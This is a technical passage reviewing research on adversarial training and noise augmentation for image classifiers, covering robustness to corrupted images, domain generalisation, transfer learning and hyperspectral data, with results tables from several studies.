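Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that adversarial examples and errors on noisy images have the same cause. The argument is exact for a linear classifier. Suppose an image lies at distance d from the decision boundary, and we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters, and that part also has standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. If the classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, then

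$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 per cent, d is 0.23. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise of that size has a typical length of 5.5. A classifier that withstands 99 per cent of random changes of length 5.5 can therefore still fail on a chosen change more than 20 times shorter.

The formula also suggests why adversarial training helps against noise more than noise training helps against attacks. Doubling the distance, to 0.47, would cut the error rate in noise from 1 per cent to about two in a million, so a noise-trained model would have to reduce its noise errors by that much just to double the distance.

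Ford and colleagues found that the nearest errors were mostly about as far away as the linear formula predicts, even though deep networks do not have flat decision boundaries. They also apply a theorem that holds for any classifier. If a classifier gets a share μ (below one half) of an image's noisy copies wrong, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). A model that resists attacks on noisy images must therefore make few errors in noise, but the theorem doesn't constrain its accuracy on clean images.

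Noise training did lower clean accuracy on ImageNet. The team trained Inception v3 with a noise level drawn at random for each image, between zero and a maximum:

| Maximum σ | Clean training accuracy (%) | Clean test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no noise) | 91.5 | 75.9 |
| 0.1 | 90.8 | 75.5 |
| 0.2 | 89.9 | 75.2 |
| 0.4 | 87.7 | 74.2 |
| 0.6 | 86.1 | 73.3 |
| 0.8 | 84.6 | 72.4 |

The gap between training and test accuracy shrank from 15.6 to 12.2 points, so the noise acted as a regulariser. But test accuracy still fell, because training accuracy dropped by more than the gap shrank.

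On corrupted images, Ford and colleagues compared noise training with the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. The benchmark was CIFAR-10-C, the small-image counterpart of ImageNet-C. These are average accuracies for each group of corruptions, calculated from the published results for each one:

| Corruptions | Ordinary training (%) | Gaussian noise, σ up to 0.1 (%) | Adversarial training (%) |
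|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (3) | 58.5 | 88.1 | 77.8 |
| Blur (5) | 74.6 | 76.5 | 81.8 |
| Weather (3) | 89.2 | 83.5 | 80.8 |
| Digital (4) | 82.1 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| All 15 | 76.3 | 81.2 | 80.9 |
| All except noise (12) | 80.7 | 79.4 | 81.8 |

Over all 15 corruptions, adversarial training and training with Gaussian noise perform about equally well. When the noise corruptions are excluded, adversarial training beats ordinary training by one point, and Gaussian noise does worse than ordinary training. Adversarial training's advantage over Gaussian noise on the remaining corruptions comes mostly from blur. This is some evidence that adversarial perturbations help more than random ones on shifts that don't resemble noise, but it is limited to one adversarial network and two noise levels. The higher noise level, up to 0.4, did worse than ordinary training overall.

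Adversarial training and Gaussian noise both did badly on fog and low contrast. At the most severe contrast reduction, accuracy was 85.7 per cent with ordinary training, 55.3 with adversarial training and 19.4 with Gaussian noise. A likely reason is that these corruptions shrink the differences between neighbouring pixels. If contrast falls to a fifth, an edge of 40 brightness levels becomes an edge of 8. An attack with ε = 8 can erase such an edge, so adversarial training trains the network not to rely on edges that faint.

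On MNIST, a network's accuracy on digits with Gaussian noise was 78.2 per cent after adversarial training, compared with 96.9 per cent after ordinary training. Ford and colleagues attribute the drop to the network having learned to round pixels to black or white, which removes small L-infinity perturbations but not larger noise.

The ImageNet results cover only noise training, because the team had no robust network to test. Training with noise of σ up to 0.4 raised average accuracy from 45.0 to 52.6 per cent on the corruptions the team could generate, excluding Gaussian noise. Excluding shot and impulse noise as well reduces the gain from 7.6 to 3.0 points. The file format also affected accuracy. On the strongest Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network scored 57 per cent when the team applied the corruption directly, but only 10 per cent on the benchmark's published files, which have extra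 JPEG compression.

### Tuned noise and learned noise on ImageNet-C

In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) used the published ImageNet-C files to compare random noise, an adversarial form of noise and standard adversarial training. They fine-tuned a trained ResNet-50 on batches of half clean and half noisy images, and tried a range of noise levels. The best standard deviation was about 0.5, half the range from black to white. A single well-chosen level worked better than a mixture of levels.

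Their adversarial method trains a second network, the generator, to produce the noise. The generator turns Gaussian noise into noise with a different distribution, treating each pixel separately, and the method scales the result to a fixed L2 length. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Update the generator to raise the classifier's loss on noisy images.
2. Update the classifier on a batch of 50 per cent clean images, 30 per cent images with the generator's current noise and 20 per cent images with noise from earlier versions of the generator.

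The team also replaces the generator with a new one at regular intervals, so that it does not keep producing one kind of noise. The method learns which distribution of noise is hardest for the classifier and draws from it at random, whereas PGD looks for the worst change to a particular image. The median length of noise needed to cause an error in an ordinary ResNet-50 was 16 for the learned noise and 39 for Gaussian noise.

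The table separates noise from the other corruptions. The noise column is approximate because it is calculated from the averages with and without the noise corruptions.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy (%) | Noise (3) | Other corruptions (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 27 | 42.3 |
| Standard adversarial training | about 60 | 18 | 32.0 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9 | 59 | 47.1 |
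| Learned adversarial noise | 76.0 | 65 | 47.7 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 40 | 50.4 |
| Learned noise with local patterns, plus random styles | 74.1 | 61 | 50.6 |

Learned noise beat Gaussian noise by about six points on the noise corruptions but by only 0.6 points on the other corruptions. The 0.6-point gain is small enough for differences between training runs to matter. It also disappeared without the noise from earlier generators, when accuracy on these corruptions was 46.5 per cent, slightly lower than with Gaussian noise. On MNIST-C, a comparable benchmark for digits, Rusak and colleagues got similar results from learned and Gaussian noise.

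AugMix, which is random, did better than either kind of noise on the 12 other corruptions and had the highest clean accuracy. The method in the last row matches AugMix on these corruptions only by adding random changes of artistic style, which lower clean accuracy by more than three points. Rusak and colleagues point out that some of AugMix's operations may resemble the test corruptions, but the results still favour varied random augmentation for shifts other than noise.

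Standard adversarial training lowered the ImageNet network's accuracy on both groups of corruptions, although it had raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. The ImageNet network also lost about 15 points of clean accuracy, compared with about eight for the CIFAR-10 network, and this larger loss probably explains much of its low score on corrupted images. AdvProp, which used weaker attacks and kept clean images in training, improved results on the same benchmark. The effect of adversarial training on corrupted images therefore depends heavily on how much clean accuracy the network loses.

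### Adversarial examples as fictitious domains

Corruptions degrade an image without changing what it shows. A change of domain, such as from handwritten digits to house numbers, can alter colour, background and shape together. In *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2018), Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues tried to prepare a network for such changes using training data from a single domain.

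They imagine a fictitious domain that is hard for the current network but still close to the training data. They measure closeness by the output h of the network's last hidden layer rather than by pixels, because images with similar content tend to have similar features there. A new image could then have quite different colours and still count as close. The search for it solves

$$\max_{u}\; L(\theta,u,y) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|h(u)-h(x)\|_2^2$$

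A larger γ keeps the new image u closer to the original x. The method works as follows:

1. Train the network on the current dataset for a while (100 updates in the digit experiments).
2. Draw images from the dataset and change each one by gradient ascent on the formula above (15 steps for digits).
3. Add the changed images to the dataset, with their original labels.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 K times, then train on the enlarged dataset.

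This method keeps its perturbed images, unlike PGD training. Later rounds can start from images that earlier rounds changed, so the data can move further from the original domain.

The formula penalizes distance instead of setting a fixed limit, which changes how much the perturbation adds to the objective. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, the best small step is g/γ, and it raises the objective by about ‖g‖²/(2γ). PGD with an L2 limit of ε would instead add about ε‖g‖. Volpi and colleagues' method therefore puts relatively more weight on examples with large gradients.

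They trained on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested on four other sets: SVHN's house numbers, MNIST-M (digits on coloured backgrounds), SYN (synthetic digits) and USPS (handwritten digits from postcodes). These are the results with γ = 1:

| Test set | Ordinary training (%) | One round (%) | Four rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 28.3 | 28.4 | 33.5 |
| MNIST-M | 54.8 | 55.7 | 58.4 |
| SYN | 40.6 | 41.8 | 44.1 |
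| USPS | 78.9 | 77.8 | 76.8 |

Accuracy fell on USPS, which is the set most similar to MNIST according to *Adversarially Adaptive Normalization for Single Domain Generalization* (2021), and rose on the other three. Volpi and colleagues suspect a trade-off between accuracy on distant domains and accuracy on nearby ones. If so, the method is a poor choice when the shift is likely to be mild.

Nobody can tune γ on a domain that is unknown during training. The team therefore trained seven networks with different values of γ and, for each test image, used the most confident one. For a fair comparison, they also trained seven networks the ordinary way. With this change, accuracy also rose on the three distant sets but not on USPS.

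A second experiment used SYNTHIA, a set of computer-generated street scenes in which the network labels every pixel. The score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions. When the network was trained on highway scenes, the adversarial method raised the score in all 50 combinations of training weather, test location and test weather. For a network trained only on highways at night, the average score on city scenes rose from 11.7 to 20.5. But when the network was trained on city scenes in spring, the method lowered the score in nine of ten tests.

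Volpi and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training, dropout and ridge regularisation, but not with random augmentation. Random shifts of colour and brightness would be an obvious control, particularly for a network trained only on night scenes. The experiments therefore show that the extra images can help on distant domains, but they don't show that an adversarial search is needed to produce them.

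Later work continued to use adversarial search. *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization* (2020) creates several fictitious domains, which must differ from the original in distribution but stay within a set distance of it in feature space. The 2026 method for cell images has a similar aim and simulates differences between laboratory runs.

### Fine-tuning on other tasks

Transfer learning adapts a network trained on one task to another task. Two studies from 2020 started from networks adversarially trained on ImageNet. Neither used attacks during adaptation, so they tested whether adversarial training produces more useful features.

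*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* compared adversarially robust networks with ordinary ones on 12 image-classification tasks in two settings. The fixed-feature setting trains only a new final layer, while the full-network setting updates all the weights. The table gives results for five of the tasks and the average of all 12.

| New task | Fixed features, ordinary (%) | Fixed features, adversarial (%) | Full network, ordinary (%) | Full network, adversarial (%) |
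|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3 | 95.5 | 97.7 | 98.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1 | 81.2 | 86.2 | 89.2 |
| Aircraft models | 38.5 | 44.2 | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 82.9 | 85.2 | 86.5 | 87.9 |
| Flowers | 91.8 | 92.1 | 97.1 | 96.9 |
| Average of 12 | 68.5 | 73.6 | 86.6 | 87.3 |

The gains are large with fixed features, though the two CIFAR datasets account for more than half of the total. With full fine-tuning, the average gain is only about 0.75 points, presumably because the network can then learn the features it lacked.

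For each task, the team searched over architectures and perturbation sizes (ε). They picked the best ε with one set of random seeds and measured accuracy with another. The separate seeds guard against a lucky run, but the paper mentions no separate validation images for choosing ε. Adversarial training also had more settings to search, since ordinary training has no ε.

The best L2 limit, ε, was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most of the other tasks. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* suggests that larger values suit tasks that do not depend on fine detail. CIFAR images are enlarged from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 before they enter the network, so each pixel becomes a block of 49. This makes a change to the small image seven times as large in the L2 norm, so a limit of 3 corresponds to about 0.43 at the original size. When every dataset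 was shrunk to 32 × 32 and enlarged again, larger values of ε became better for the other tasks too.

When adversarially trained at ε = 3, ResNet-50 was 13 points less accurate on ImageNet than with ordinary training. The team proposes that robustness helps transfer while lost accuracy hurts it. Consistent with this, among six architectures trained at ε = 3, those with higher ImageNet accuracy did better on CIFAR-10.

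Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, studied how the benefit depends on the amount of fine-tuning data. They trained four ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, one ordinarily and three adversarially, with attacks limited to an L2 length of 3 or an L-infinity size of 4/255 or 8/255. They then fine-tuned 14,400 copies on subsets of six datasets. The adversarially trained networks had a larger advantage when there were few images for fine-tuning, and they reached good accuracy in fewer epochs. The gains were greatest on SVHN and KMNIST, the datasets least like ImageNet.

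The main results use the L2 limit of 3, which had the highest test accuracy of the three. Utrera and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a network trained with an L-infinity limit of 5 did worse than an ordinary one on both CIFAR datasets. But the other 2020 study found gains on both datasets with L-infinity limits from 0.5/255 to 8/255, so the choice of norm does not explain the disagreement.

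Some of the benefit may come from adversarially trained networks relying less on texture. Ordinary ImageNet networks rely heavily on texture, which often differs between datasets. On Stylized-ImageNet, where the images' textures have been altered, Utrera and colleagues' adversarially trained network scored 20.1 per cent without further training, compared with 11.4 per cent for the ordinary network. After fine-tuning on these images, the scores were 64.2 and 36.1 per cent.

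Random augmentation can also discourage reliance on texture. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* compares adversarially trained networks with networks trained on Stylized-ImageNet, and the adversarially trained networks did better on every task. This makes it less likely that all methods of reducing reliance on texture would work equally well. But the study did not test networks trained with random noise, and Utrera and colleagues' main experiments compare only adversarial and ordinary training. The noise-trained ResNet-50 of Rusak and colleagues would be a good control, since it keeps almost all of its ImageNet accuracy.

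Only the pre-training takes extra computation, since fine-tuning takes the same amount with either kind of network. Both teams published their code, and the trained networks from the 12-task study are also available, so others can use them without computing the attacks again.

### Unfamiliar objects and applied fields

A classifier cannot correctly label an object that belongs to none of its classes, but it can flag the object as unfamiliar. Krumpl and colleagues tested this ability in their 56 ResNet-50 networks, using 21 detection methods and eight sets of unfamiliar images. Among networks less accurate than the original ResNet-50, most of which were adversarially trained, lower accuracy tended to go with worse detection. Detection also declined slightly among the most accurate networks. Krumpl and colleagues link this decline to heavy regularisation, including MixUp and CutMix, which makes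 familiar and unfamiliar images harder to tell apart. A network that gains accuracy from adversarial training or random augmentation may therefore not get better at detecting unfamiliar objects.

The 2025 bird-sound study reported gains on recordings that differed from the training data, but evidence from hyperspectral imaging is more mixed. A hyperspectral camera records hundreds of narrow bands of light for each point on the ground, which helps distinguish crops, soils and building materials. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (2025), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues trained six networks on each of four datasets, with and without attacks. Adversarial training raised clean accuracy in 14 of the 24 cases, lowered it in nine and left it unchanged in one.

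| Dataset | Networks that improved | Average change in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pavia | 2 of 6 | −0.5 |
| Salinas | 4 of 6 | +0.3 |
| Houston | 5 of 6 | +0.5 |
| Washington | 3 of 6 | 0.0 |

The average change over all 24 cases is less than 0.1 points. Adversarial training also concentrated the remaining errors in one class on some datasets. On a Pavia dataset, for instance, the network mislabelled many kinds of ground, especially bare soil, as meadow. The team suspects that the perturbations blur subtle differences between spectra. One of its two remedies reduces these errors by adding random augmentation of the spectra to adversarial training.
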